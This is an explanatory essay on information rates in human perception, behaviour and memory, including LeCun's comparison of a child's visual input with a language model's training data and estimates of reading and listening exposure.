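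The low estimate comes from *The restless brain* (Raichle, 2015), which argues that the brain's own continuous activity matters more than its responses to the outside world. Raichle estimates that 10¹⁰ bits a second reach the retina and 10⁶ leave it. The output is one bit a second per axon, lower than the average for any cell type in the guinea pig study. This would be right if about 90% of what ganglion cells transmit repeated what other cells transmit, but Raichle doesn't give a measurement of this overlap.

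Simple scenes also produce low rates. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* lists an experiment in which rabbit ganglion cells transmitted only 1.8 to 3 bits a second in response to flashing spots, and another in which two groups of guinea pig cells transmitted 13 and 21 bits a second. In *Photoreceptive retinal ganglion cells control the information rate of the optic nerve*, Milosavljevic, Storchi and colleagues (2018) found that ganglion cells can transmit more in brighter light, because a small group of cells in the inner retina measures the ambient light and raises their firing rate. Koch's estimate is therefore the most useful of the three for someone looking around in daylight, but the average over all waking hours is probably lower.

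The data rate beyond the optic nerve is even less certain. Raichle writes that only 10⁴ bits a second reach the layer of the visual cortex that receives signals from the eyes, but Zheng and Meister write that the signals get from the retina to the visual cortex with little loss. Raichle's figure would mean that each of the million axons carries, on average, one bit every 100 seconds, which is hard to reconcile with recordings from single neurons.

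### Hearing and touch

The other senses have far fewer nerve fibres. Each ear has about 30,000, compared with a million for each eye. Koch and colleagues cite a study of frogs in which auditory fibres used up to 90% of their capacity when the sounds were similar to natural ones, about three times the share for optic fibres. If human auditory fibres did the same at similar firing rates, each would carry about 26 bits a second and each ear about 0.8 Mbit/s. Auditory fibres can fire faster than that, but both ears together probably transmit no more than 1.4 Mbit/s about a piece of music, because a compact disc stores stereo sound at that rate and few listeners can tell it from the original.

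Roughly 200,000 touch fibres serve the body's skin. They would carry about 2 Mbit/s if each sent 9 bits a second, but most send almost nothing unless something presses on the skin or moves across it. Hearing and touch together therefore come to perhaps 3 Mbit/s at most, compared with 17.5 Mbit/s for two eyes at Koch's rate.

### A four-year-old and a language model

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and for years Meta's chief AI scientist, uses the optic nerve to argue that text alone cannot produce human-level intelligence. In slides for a talk in September 2025, LeCun (2025) compares a child's first four years with the training corpus of a large language model:

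Child: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million fibres × 1 byte per second ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes

Model: 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes ≈ 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes

"A four year-old child has seen more data than an LLM!" the slide concludes.

The inputs are reasonable. Sixteen thousand hours is 11 waking hours a day, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro was trained on more than 32 trillion tokens, so the corpus size is realistic. Three bytes per token is a little low for English. At three quarters of a word per token and 5.5 characters per word, a token takes about 4.1 bytes. That would raise the corpus to 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes, slightly more than the child's total, so it is safer to treat the two as equal.

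LeCun used to claim a much larger difference. In March 2024, he said the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second, or 10¹⁵ bytes in four years, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. That was 50 times his total for text, which was 10¹³ tokens at 2 bytes each. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) gives the calculation behind this version, which assumes 10 bytes a second for each fibre. Another version, quoted in Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*, puts the rate at "about one megabyte per second, give or take". At a conference in Paris in 2026, LeCun put the totals for the child and the text at about 10¹⁴ bytes each, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*.

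LeCun first estimated that visual input exceeded AI training text by a factor of 50, but his later estimates of the two were about equal. The later comparison used a text corpus about 4.5 times larger and a data rate for the optic nerve ten times lower. Reports sometimes mix the two versions. The Decoder, for example, combines the earlier rate of 20 megabytes a second with the later total of 10¹⁴ bytes, but that rate would produce 10¹⁵ bytes.

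LeCun's later rate of 8 bits per second per fibre is almost the same as Koch's 8.75. His earlier rate of 80 bits was close to Zheng and Meister's ceiling. The table shows the same calculation for each estimate, assuming two eyes and 16,000 hours.

| Rate used | Both eyes, megabytes per second | Bytes by age four | Multiple of a 0.9 × 10¹⁴-byte corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raichle, optic nerve | 0.25 | 1.4 × 10¹³ | 0.16 |
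| LeCun, 2025 | 2 | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | 1.3 |
| Koch and colleagues, optic nerve | 2.2 | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 1.4 |
| LeCun, 2024 | 20 | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 13 |
| Zheng and Meister, optic nerve ceiling | 25 | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 16 |
| Zheng and Meister, cone capacity | 400 | 2.3 × 10¹⁶ | 260 |

The child receives between one-sixth and 16 times as much data as the model, depending on which of the three estimates for the optic nerve is used. Measuring at the cones instead would make the child's total hundreds of times the model's.

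The gap in speed between a person and a pod is also much smaller when sensory input is counted. A pod that processes 120 million tokens a second, as many as 23 million adults read in that time, takes in about 490 megabytes a second at 4.1 bytes per token. That is about 220 times the flow through one person's optic nerves at Koch's rate. DeepSeek's actual training run for V3 processed 3.1 million tokens a second, or about 13 megabytes a second, which is about six times the flow from a pair of eyes.

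### Whether the bytes are comparable

LeCun's two totals measure different things. His total for text counts bytes of storage, while his total for the child uses a rate that now matches Koch's, which is an estimate of information after subtracting noise. At one bit of information per character, a corpus of 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes holds about 1.1 × 10¹³ bytes of information. The child would then have received about 11 times as much information as the corpus holds.

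That correction favours the child too much, because Koch's method removes only a little of the redundancy in vision. It accounts for patterns within one cell's spikes over at most 40 milliseconds (eight intervals of 5 milliseconds), but not for similarities between neighbouring cells or for a wall looking the same from one minute to the next. Similarly, Shannon's estimates of the information in English based on short groups of letters were about three times as high as the one based on readers who knew the language. Nobody has measured how much new information a child's view contains for a viewer who already knows how rooms, faces and moving objects usually look. Counting both eyes adds more redundancy, since they see mostly the same scene.

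Streaming video shows roughly how much a computer can compress visual data. A high-definition film typically needs about 5 Mbit/s, because the software mostly stores what changes between frames. At that rate, 16,000 hours of video take up 3.6 × 10¹³ bytes, about 40% of LeCun's text corpus. The film covers a narrower view than the eyes, but it is sharp all over, whereas human vision is sharp only near the centre of the gaze.

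Fridman, the podcast's host, raised a different objection: language is highly compressed and may contain enough knowledge to build a model of the physical world. People write down what they have concluded from experience, so one short sentence can state that objects fall unless something holds them up. LeCun says in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that most babies have not worked this out at six months but have by ten. At Koch's rate, a ten-month-old has received about 2.6 × 10¹³ bytes through the eyes. But the baby has learned much else from the same data, and the sentence about falling objects is useless to a reader who doesn't know what an object is.

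LeCun replied to Fridman that the world is far richer than language can express. When people build something out of wood, or imagine a bottle turned on its side, they use a mental model that has little to do with words. The main disagreement is whether a model can learn that kind of knowledge from enough text, and comparing the number of bytes cannot settle it. Many current models also learn from images, audio and video.

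People born blind are a harder case for the argument, because they become as intelligent as anyone else without receiving anything through the optic nerve. If hearing and touch carry 3 Mbit/s, a blind child receives about 2 × 10¹³ bytes in four years, about a sixth of what a sighted child receives through the eyes alone and less than a quarter of LeCun's text corpus. Large amounts of visual data therefore cannot be necessary for human intelligence. This is consistent with LeCun's broader claim, which he made to Fridman, that intelligence needs some grounding in a reality, even a simulated one. A blind child gets that grounding by handling objects, moving around and finding out what happens.

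### LeCun's reply about redundancy

According to Le's notes, LeCun answers the complaint that video is repetitive by saying that self-supervised learning needs redundancy. In this kind of learning, a program hides part of the data and adjusts the network to predict the hidden part from the rest. Language models learn this way, by predicting the next token. The method works only if the visible part contains information about the hidden part. A string of random digits has as many bits per digit as possible, but no learner can predict any of it. In a video, a ball that rolls behind a sofa usually comes out the other side, so a learner can discover something about objects by predicting where it will reappear.

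Redundant data can be useful, but the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Ten hours of video of a blank wall are extremely redundant, and a learner would get almost nothing from them after the first minute. It would learn nothing from the same number of bytes of random noise. Useful data has regularities that the learner has not yet found, and neither the capacity of a nerve nor the size of a file measures how many there are.

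LeCun's research deals with this problem. A language model can give a probability to every possible next token because the vocabulary is finite, but no one knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video. When a camera pans across a room, the earlier frames don't determine the texture of the carpet about to appear. LeCun told Fridman that he and his colleagues had spent about ten years trying to learn from video by predicting the missing parts in full, and called the results "a complete failure".

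LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One part of the network turns the complete image or video into a compact description. A second part does the same with a damaged or partial copy, and a third learns to predict the first description from the second. The descriptions can leave out whatever is unpredictable, such as a carpet's texture. AMI, the company LeCun founded after leaving Meta, is developing this approach. According to The Next Web, he says its video models already detect when something physically impossible happens on screen.

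If LeCun is right about how to learn from video, a good learner discards most of the bytes in his comparison. People seem to discard even more, since their behaviour carries only about 10 bits a second. Experiments that train models on video recorded from a child's point of view test more directly what a model can learn from such data.

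## How much of that input reaches behaviour and memory

The two optic nerves together probably carry about 17 million bits a second, but a person typing, playing a video game or memorising cards acts on only about ten. Zheng and Meister got the figure of ten by reviewing several decades of measurements of behavioural throughput, which is the number of bits per second that a person's choices, speech or recall demonstrably carry.

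### Typing, cards and cubes

An expert typist copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or two words a second. With five characters per word and Shannon's one bit per character, the calculation is:

2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits per second

If all the keys were equally likely, each keystroke would carry about five bits. But English is predictable, and typists depend on that predictability. They slow down drastically when copying random characters. At Shannon's lower and upper bounds of 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, a typist entering 10 characters a second would produce between 6 and 13 bits a second. Most people type more slowly. The New York Times (2024) reports that 168,000 volunteers in a Finnish study averaged 51 words a minute, or about 4 bits a second.

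The general formula subtracts one entropy from another:

throughput = entropy of the actions − entropy that remains for someone who knows the task

Someone who has not seen the manuscript can only partly predict the next few keystrokes, but someone who has seen it can predict all of them if the typist makes no mistakes, so the second term is zero. The force of a keystroke or a delay of a millisecond does not count because it does not change the text.

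Typing could be slow simply because fingers are slow. Memory contests avoid this problem because they separate looking from moving. In Speed Cards, contestants look through a shuffled deck and then recall the order of all 52 cards, starting five minutes after they first saw it. The record in 2018 was 12.74 seconds of looking, or about a quarter of a second per card:

52! ≈ 8 × 10⁶⁷ ≈ 2²²⁶ possible orders

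226 ÷ 12.74 ≈ 17.7 bits per second

Blindfolded cubing gives a similar result. In 2023, Tommy Cherry studied a scrambled Rubik's cube for about 5.5 seconds, put on a blindfold and solved it in about 7 more. A cube has 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, or about 2⁶⁵, so Cherry took in 11.8 bits a second while studying it. If the hands were the main limit, studying the cube should take much less time than solving it. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister uses the similar rates for perception and movement to answer the objection that slow fingers are the main limit.

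| Activity | Bits per second | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes |
| Pressing the key for a lamp that lights up | about 5 | reaction times with different numbers of lamps |
| Tetris, top players | about 7 | possible placements of each piece |
| Typing English | 10 | 120 words a minute |
| StarCraft, professionals | 10 | up to 1,000 actions a minute |
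| Moving the arm between targets | 10–12 | speed and accuracy in short bursts |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 11.8 | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds |
| Listening to English | about 13 | 160 words a minute |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 17.7 | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds |
| Reading English | 28–45 | letters covered by each pause of the eyes |
| Recognising drawings | 30–50 | objects named after half a second |
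| Speech in 17 languages | 39 | information in the sounds |

The number for Tetris looks too low. A T-shaped piece has up to 36 possible placements, or 5.2 bits, and the best players place three to four pieces a second, which would give 16 to 21 bits a second. That is an upper limit, because good players seriously consider only a few placements.

### The measurements well above ten

The figure of 39 bits a second for speech measures information in the sounds, which still includes much of the redundancy of language. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) also cites an estimate of about 13 bits a second at the level of words. That matches Zheng and Meister's calculation for someone speaking 160 words a minute.

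The estimate for reading comes from eye movements. A reader's eyes typically pause for 200 to 250 milliseconds and cover 7 to 9 letters at each pause, or 28 to 45 letters a second. This measures how many letters the eyes cover, not how much the reader takes in. The same method would give only about 20 bits a second for an adult who reads four words a second. People who skim at 700 words a minute cover about 60 letters a second but understand less.

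The estimate for drawings comes from a 1956 experiment by Sziklai, who showed 50 people 16 line drawings for half a second. Everyone recognised at least one object, most people recognised two, and one person named three. Choosing one noun from a vocabulary of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so recognising two objects in half a second is a rate of 40 bits a second. But people may have kept working out what they had seen after the drawings disappeared. If that took another half second, the rate would be 20 bits a second.

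Ten bits a second is therefore a round number for results between about 5 and 50. It also isn't clear that people process information at a constant rate. In the 1950s, Hick and Hyman measured how long people took to press the key for whichever lamp lit up. The time rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of lamps, which suggests a fixed processing speed. At 5 bits a second, for example, doubling the number of lamps adds a fifth of a second.

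In *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* (Lam and Zénon, 2021), eleven people continuously followed a moving target with a joystick, and most took 230 to 270 milliseconds to respond to its movements. The researchers counted only the information people had to take from the screen, not what they could predict from the target's earlier path. Their information rate ranged from 1 to 12 bits a second and was highest when the path was hardest to predict. People seem to put in only as much effort as the task rewards, so ten bits a second is closer to a ceiling for a single task than to a constant rate.

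### The factor of a hundred million

Zheng and Meister divide the capacity of the cones in one eye, rounded to a billion bits a second, by the typist's ten:

10⁹ ÷ 10 = 10⁸

They call this ratio the sifting number and suggest that it may be the largest unexplained number in brain science. Its size depends on where one measures the input. With Koch's estimate of 8.75 million bits a second for one optic nerve, the ratio is about 900,000. The cone figure is also a maximum that ordinary scenes rarely approach, while the typist actually produces ten bits a second. Even the smaller ratio is enormous, and twofold differences in a person's speed between tasks explain almost none of it.

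Zhaoping (2025), in *Vision*, gives similar figures: 10⁹ bits a second at the light-sensitive cells, 10⁷ in the optic nerve and about 40 for what a person recognises. The retina mostly compresses the data, and the brain discards most of what remains. Crowding is one sign of this. People looking straight ahead can read a large letter off to one side if it stands alone, but not if other letters surround it. The letters are far enough apart that the same cones are unlikely to pick up more than one, so the information must be lost after the cones. In Zhaoping's theory, the loss begins where signals leave the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process input from the eyes.

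Some of the information people never recognise still affects what they do. In one experiment that Zhaoping describes, people searched a display for a bar with an unusual tilt. The researchers showed one irrelevant bar to the right eye and all the others to the left. People cannot tell which eye an image comes from, but the participants' first eye movement went to the irrelevant bar half the time when it was 7.3 degrees from the centre, and three quarters of the time when it was 12 degrees from it. Only the primary visual cortex has many neurons that respond to a single eye, so it probably directed their gaze.

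### One thing at a time

Early vision is massively parallel. The primary visual cortex has about 10,000 modules, each with some 100,000 neurons that analyse one small patch of the view. Later stages seem to work on one thing at a time. When two signals arrive close together and each needs its own response, people delay the second response until they have dealt with the first, a delay called the psychological refractory period. *Artificial Stupidity* lists it with two other bottlenecks: the attentional blink, in which people often miss a target that appears soon after another one, and the small capacity of visual short-term memory.

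Everyday tasks show the same limit. People at a noisy party can follow one conversation but not several at once, although hearing them all would be useful. Chess grandmasters consider lines of play one by one, even though examining many simultaneously would give them a great advantage.

Listeners also have very little time to process speech. *Sequence Memory Constraints Give Rise to Language-Like Structure through Iterated Learning* describes this limit as a "Now-or-Never bottleneck". Speakers produce five or six syllables a second, but a listener's memory of the raw sound fades in less than 100 milliseconds, and people can remember only four to seven unrelated items in order. Listeners therefore have to combine sounds into words, and words into larger units, before new speech replaces them.

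If people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel at ten bits a second each, as Meister suggests in Scientific American, the total would be 10,000 bits a second and much less of the gap would need explaining. Psychologists often say that tasks compete for limited neural resources, but nobody has identified a resource scarce enough to prevent parallel thought. One realistic model of a simple decision needs only 2,000 neurons. AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, sorts photographs into 1,000 categories with 650,000 units, and that many neurons would fit in a few square millimetres of cortex. A fruit fly flies, courts and fights with fewer than 200,000 neurons. The human prefrontal cortex, which is heavily involved in planning and decisions, has enough neurons for 5,000 fly brains.

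Perhaps the brain needs those neurons to switch between tasks. Drivers look at the road, then the mirror, then the speedometer, and need different information from each. Making tea takes about 45 short subtasks. The brain may need a lot of circuitry to connect the right inputs, memories and actions several times a second. Most laboratory experiments would miss this, because they have an animal or a person repeat one simple choice.

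Another explanation for why thinking is serial comes from evolution. Early nervous systems steered animals towards food, and an animal can only be in one place and move in one direction at a time. Human thought may have inherited this limit, but that would not explain how a brain with billions of neurons enforces it.

### Balance, movement and the choice of task

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip. With those included, he said, "you're going to end up with a vastly higher bit rate". But he called the argument for a low rate "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories. He and Pruszynski published a reply to the estimate in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025, titled *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*.

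Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, has estimated how much information posture involves. It takes 14 major groups of joints, gives each ten possible positions and samples them ten times a second:

14 × log₂ 10 × 10 ≈ 465 bits per second

This calculation assumes that every joint can move from any position to any other in a tenth of a second. If each joint could only stay where it was or move one position in either direction, the total would be about 220 bits a second. The true number is lower still, because joints move together in regular patterns when a person walks. The figure of 465 bits is too high for the same reason that five bits per keystroke is too high for the typist, which is that both count the possible options and ignore how predictable they are.

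Even so, the body's total could easily exceed ten bits a second. Lam and Zénon measured up to 12 bits a second for a target that moved along only one dimension, and a person who trips has to correct many joints at once. Nobody has established whether the rates for several such corrections can be added together. Zheng and Meister's only whole-animal figure comes from a tethered fly, which turned in response to a rotating scene. They calculated 0.62 bits a second for its turning force, about a hundredth of what one neuron in its visual system transmits about the same kind of scene. But they measured only one dimension of flight, and a freely flying insect may use more information.

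Jiang points out that throughput, as defined, counts only what matters to the chosen task. Turning one face of a Rubik's cube requires positioning the fingers, keeping a grip and correcting the movement by touch, but none of this adds to the count because it all serves a single decision. A pianist's measured throughput would be higher if the task included the timing and force of each note as well as hitting the right keys. Zheng and Meister reply that the measurement needs a task, because otherwise the entropy of a movement grows without limit as the observer measures it more finely.

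Ten bits a second therefore measures how fast people make choices that matter to a task. Jiang points out that people rely on their bodies, practised habits and shared knowledge for much of the rest. For example, a remark containing few bits can convey a great deal to a friend who already knows the background.

Such a low rate is compatible with the vivid detail people seem to see everywhere. Vision is sharp only near the centre of the gaze, and the rest of the scene seems sharp because people can look at any part of it whenever they want. Photographic memory doesn't contradict the low rate either. One famous artist draws whole cities after a helicopter flight. If the artist correctly drew 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 styles, after 45 minutes in the air, that would be 10,000 bits in 2,700 seconds, or about 4 bits a second.

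A 1970 report described a person who could combine two patterns of random dots seen on different days, which would have required about 100 bits a second. Zheng and Meister doubt the report because no supporting reports followed.

### What a kitten learns from stripes

People might also absorb information without noticing it. The visual system develops partly through experience, and a child sees an enormous number of images. Zheng and Meister answer this with an experiment on kittens that grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. Because the kittens could tilt their heads, they saw lines within about 20 degrees of vertical on either side, a range of 40 degrees instead of the usual 180. Some of the wiring in their visual cortex changed as a result. Even if their brains had adapted perfectly to the new range, the change would represent very little information:

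log₂ (180 ÷ 40) ≈ 2 bits

Zheng and Meister argue that other simple properties of scenes, such as the usual mix of colours or of coarse and fine detail, also amount to a few bits each. These properties are much the same in every part of the view, so the brain does not need to learn them separately for each location. The retina has millions of neurons but only about 100 types, and each type repeats the same circuit across the view. Convolutional networks such as AlexNet similarly apply one small set of parameters at every position in an image.

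This argument shows less than they claim. The two bits measure how much the range narrowed, not the information needed to specify it. Specifying both ends to the nearest degree would take about 15 bits. That is still tiny, but the striped room contained very little else to learn. An ordinary environment also contains faces, materials and objects that look different from every side.

AlexNet learned about 60 million parameters, more than two million of them in the layers that reuse the same numbers across the image. Many of those parameters are probably unnecessary, and a parameter is not the same as a bit of learned information, but learning to recognise objects evidently takes far more than a few bits. The kitten experiment therefore shows that the brain can learn simple visual averages from only a few bits, but it sets no limit on how much people learn unconsciously. Zheng and Meister make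 a stronger argument when they say that nobody has offered a convincing account of how large amounts of information would reach memory without passing through perception.

### Brain implants as a way round the limit

Elon Musk has said that his company Neuralink aims to connect brains and computers at high bandwidth because communicating through the fingers is too slow. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would communicate through such an implant at about ten bits a second, no faster than he could by telephone. The implants they review are slower. One decodes imagined handwriting at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits a second, and another decodes attempted speech at up to 62 words a minute, or about 5 bits a second.

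Paradromics' implant has achieved a much higher rate, over 200 bits a second, but in a different kind of test. In *SONIC*, a 2025 preprint, researchers played rapid sequences of tones to sheep and identified the tones from activity in the auditory cortex. The researchers chose the tones, so the rate measures how quickly sounds could be recovered from a sensory area, rather than how quickly the sheep could choose or express anything.

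To let a person communicate, Jiang argues, a computer must read their brain activity and also distinguish what they want to say from words they are only reading, considering or suppressing. A better implant can reduce errors and save time by predicting the next word. But the more brain activity it reads, the more its speed depends on how fast the person can confirm a message.

Sending more data into the brain has not worked well. Electrodes in the retina can pass camera images to the surviving cells of blind patients, but after decades of work all these patients are still legally blind. Zheng and Meister instead recommend a computer that describes the scene aloud. At ten bits a second, it could name the people and objects that matter, though it could not give the patient the experience of seeing.

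Implants can still be valuable to people who cannot speak or move. They restore a channel that other people already have, which is easier than giving anyone a much faster one.

### What a person keeps over a lifetime

If ten bits a second is the most a person can take in, it also limits what they can remember. Zheng and Meister imagine someone who learns at that rate without sleeping for 100 years, or about 3.2 × 10⁹ seconds:

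10 × 3.2 × 10⁹ = 3.2 × 10¹⁰ bits ≈ 4 gigabytes

They add at most 0.8 gigabytes for the genome, on the generous assumption that each of its three billion bases independently affects the brain and contributes two bits. The total is under 5 gigabytes, about 10,000 times less than the roughly 60 terabytes that synaptic strengths could store. Using the Speed Cards rate instead of ten bits per second would raise the learned part only to about 7 gigabytes. But the calculation has the same weakness as the kitten argument, because it gives an upper limit only if people learn little unconsciously.

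In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer instead estimated how much people store in memory from what they could remember. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* explains that this avoids having to guess how many synapses contribute to memory and how much each one stores. In one of Landauer's methods, people looked at many pictures and later picked out the ones they had seen. He assumed that the brain stores each picture as a random string of bits. If the strings were short, a new picture would often match an old one by chance, so he could estimate the length of the strings from the number of mistakes.

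Suppose a person has seen 1,000 pictures and remembers each as a string of bits. If each string had 10 bits, there would be only 1,024 different strings, and 62% of new pictures would match an old one. With 14 bits, only 6% would. Landauer estimated 10 to 14 bits per picture, and two later studies of adults and children gave results in the same range. Landauer also used a dictionary to estimate how many words Stanford students knew, and allowed 30 to 50 bits for each word.

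According to *An Introductory Review of Information Theory in the Context of Computational Neuroscience* (2011), Landauer concluded that people learn about two bits a second and, after forgetting, keep about two billion bits over a lifetime, or roughly 250 megabytes. His method assumes random strings for convenience and doesn't describe how the brain stores pictures. A real memory of a picture may also include details that the test doesn't cover, so the method measures only the memory people need to pass the test.

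*Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) estimates how much an English speaker knows about the language itself. For each part of the language, it compares a learner's uncertainty before and after learning. It assumes a vocabulary of 40,000 words and idioms.

| Knowledge | Best guess, bits | Range, bits |
|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 750 | 375 to 1,500 |
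| Forms of words | 400,000 | 200,000 to 640,000 |
| Meanings of words | 12 million | 554,000 to 40 million |
| How common words are | 80,000 | 40,000 to 120,000 |
| Grammar | 697 | 134 to 1,394 |
| Total | 12.5 million | 794,000 to 41 million |

Word meanings make up 96% of the total and are the hardest part to estimate. Mollica and Piantadosi treated each meaning as a small region in a space of 300 dimensions, such as a computer model might use to represent similarities between words. Distances in a database of related words suggested that learning a meaning takes about one bit per dimension:

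40,000 words × 300 dimensions × 1 bit = 12 million bits

For the lower limit, Mollica and Piantadosi assumed that children are born with all 40,000 concepts and only have to match each one to the right word. Picking the correct matching takes log₂(40,000!) bits, or about 554,000. Their estimate for word frequency came from an experiment in which 251 people judged which of two words was more common. The participants were right 76.6% of the time, which Mollica and Piantadosi interpret as the ability to distinguish about four levels of frequency, or two bits per word.

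The best guess of 1.5 megabytes comes to 1,900 bits a day over 18 years. At Zheng and Meister's limit of ten bits a second, a child could take that in in about three minutes, so the limit leaves plenty of room for language learning. The estimate covers only knowledge of how the language works, not what people learn by using it, such as history, recipes or the names of their neighbours.

All these estimates are far below what synapses could store. Landauer suggested that the brain may depend on "profligate use of capacity" and advised against looking only for efficient methods of storage. Zheng and Meister likewise think the spare capacity could allow simple but wasteful learning methods. Cook concludes instead that the brain must interleave many memories in the same tissue. Both explanations assume the spare capacity is real, but part of it could hold unconscious knowledge that none of the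 tests measure.

### One child, counted two ways

By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. At ten bits a second, that gives:

16,000 × 3,600 × 10 = 5.8 × 10⁸ bits ≈ 72 megabytes

LeCun's estimate for the same child's optic nerves is about 10¹⁴ bytes, more than a million times as much. A training corpus of 33 trillion tokens, at about four characters per token and one bit per character, contains:

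33 × 10¹² × 4 × 1 ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁴ bits ≈ 16.5 terabytes

The table compares the child with this corpus at different stages.

| Where one counts the child's data | Rate, bits per second | Total by age four | Compared with the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity of the cones, both eyes | 3.2 billion | 2.3 × 10¹⁶ bytes | 1,400 times as much |
| Both optic nerves | 16 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes | 7 times as much |
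| What the child recognises (Zhaoping) | 40 | 290 megabytes | 1/57,000 |
| What the child can act on (Zheng and Meister) | 10 | 72 megabytes | 1/230,000 |
| What the child learns (Landauer) | 2 | 14 megabytes | 1/1.1 million |

Depending on the stage measured, the child has received either seven times as much information as the model or a tiny fraction of the model's total. The three lower rates come mostly from adults, many of them highly skilled, so a small child's totals are probably lower than these rates suggest.

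The count at ten bits a second is more like the count for text than the optic nerve total is, because it too leaves out most of what a person could have predicted. The optic nerve total includes much of that predictable information. But a child can learn from things they never act on or describe, and the lower rows of the table leave out that learning.

The 16.5 terabytes are also the model's input, not what it retains. The 1.6 trillion parameters of DeepSeek's V4-Pro take up 3.2 terabytes at 16 bits each, so they could hold at most a fifth of the information in the corpus. Comparing the child's 72 megabytes with the whole corpus therefore sets what a person can use against what a machine has only processed. The optic nerve total is a better match for the corpus when comparing how much data each learner had available. It is unknown how much of those 10¹⁴ bytes changes a child's brain, because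 the experiments behind the lower rates test only what people can report or do.

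## How much text a person takes in, and how much a model is trained on

A person who read for 16 hours a day from birth to age 80 would get through about 6.7 billion words. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on the equivalent of about 25 trillion words, or 3,700 such lifetimes of reading. Nobody reads that much, and children get most of their language by listening, so a realistic estimate of how many words a person takes in has to start with speech.

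### Words a child hears

Children hear roughly 100,000 to 1 million words a month, according to the psychologist Michael Frank's *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023). At 160 words a minute, that is about 20 minutes to three and a half hours of continuous speech a day.

Researchers get such numbers by sampling. For a day-long recording, a child typically wears a small recorder in a pocket from morning until bedtime. Software separates adult speech from the child's own voice, the television and background noise, then estimates how many words the adults said. People transcribe short stretches to check it. If the recordings average 1,000 adult words an hour over 12 waking hours, for example, the monthly total is:

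1,000 × 12 × 30 = 360,000 words

Researchers use a few days of recordings to estimate how much speech a child hears over years. Parents may talk more than usual when they know they are being recorded, and software makes mistakes when several people speak at once. The recorder also picks up words that the child ignores.

The tenfold range reflects differences between families. The low end comes from a study of North American babies that Frank cites, so it isn't a worldwide minimum. Cultures also differ in who talks to small children. In some farming communities, adults say little to babies directly, and much of what the babies hear is conversation between other people. Counting only speech addressed to the child would therefore make these communities look much poorer in language than counting all speech nearby. Neither count measures how useful the words are. Frank (2026) points out in *Children,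 but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* that some words give a child much more information than others, for instance because the thing they refer to is in view.

### How fast people read

People take in words faster by reading than by listening. *How many words do we read per minute* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. For fiction, which has shorter words, the average was 260. Most adults read non-fiction at 175 to 300 words a minute.

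Textbooks often give 300 words a minute as the average. Brysbaert traces this partly to tests that used very easy texts, and partly to an often-repeated table based on ten readers who were probably students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Even 238 may be a little high for the general population, because most participants were university students. In one study that tested both groups, students averaged 248 and people from the wider community averaged 218.

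People read no faster in short tests than in long ones, contrary to what Brysbaert expected, although short tests gave more variable results. In the longest study, people read for 80 minutes in each of five conditions. The average speed therefore seems to hold for an hour or more, but nobody has shown that a person could keep it up for 16 hours.

### What limits reading speed

Eye movements set one limit, because the eyes take in only a few letters at each stop. Brysbaert reproduces an estimate based on four stops a second and six characters per word, including the space:

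240 stops a minute × 7 letters ÷ 6 = 280 words per minute

The speed at which people can understand language also limits how fast they read. People still understand recorded speech well when it is sped up to about 275 words a minute, but beyond that comprehension drops more quickly. *A Lingering Question Addressed* compared reading with listening and found that people's natural reading speed is very close to the speed at which they listen most efficiently. This suggests that both depend on how quickly people can recognise words and work out what a sentence means, since the match would be a coincidence if eye movements were the main limit on reading. Ordinary speech is slower, at 140 to 180 words a minute in audiobooks, partly because the speaker has to pronounce everything.

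Speed-reading courses have promised to remove these limits since at least 1959. *So Much to Read, So Little Time* (Rayner, Schotter and colleagues, 2016) reviewed the research and concluded that people are unlikely to go from 250 words a minute to 500 or 750 and still understand a text as well. At 1,000 words a minute, with their eyes stopping four times a second, readers would have to cover about 25 characters at each stop, more than three times as many as they can see clearly, so they would have to skip most of the text and guess what it said.

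Skimming works for finding a fact or getting the general idea, and it can be two to four times as fast as reading. But counting every word of a skimmed book overstates how much the person read. For people who want to read faster with full understanding, Rayner and colleagues recommend the slower method of reading a great deal and learning more words.

### Totals for a child, a student and a lifetime

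At Frank's rates, a child hears 12 million to 120 million words by the age of ten. Reading adds little at first. A child who reads for 20 minutes a day at 150 words a minute takes in about 1.1 million words a year, or 3.3 million in three years. That brings the total to about 15 million to 120 million words, and nearly all of the uncertainty comes from speech.

Frank's high estimate is that a 20-year-old who reads a lot has taken in about 400 million words. Hearing a million words a month for 20 years gives 240 million. Reading two or three 100,000-word books a week adds at least 10 million a year, or 150 million over 15 years. At 260 words a minute, that much reading takes 13 to 19 hours a week, or about two to three hours a day.

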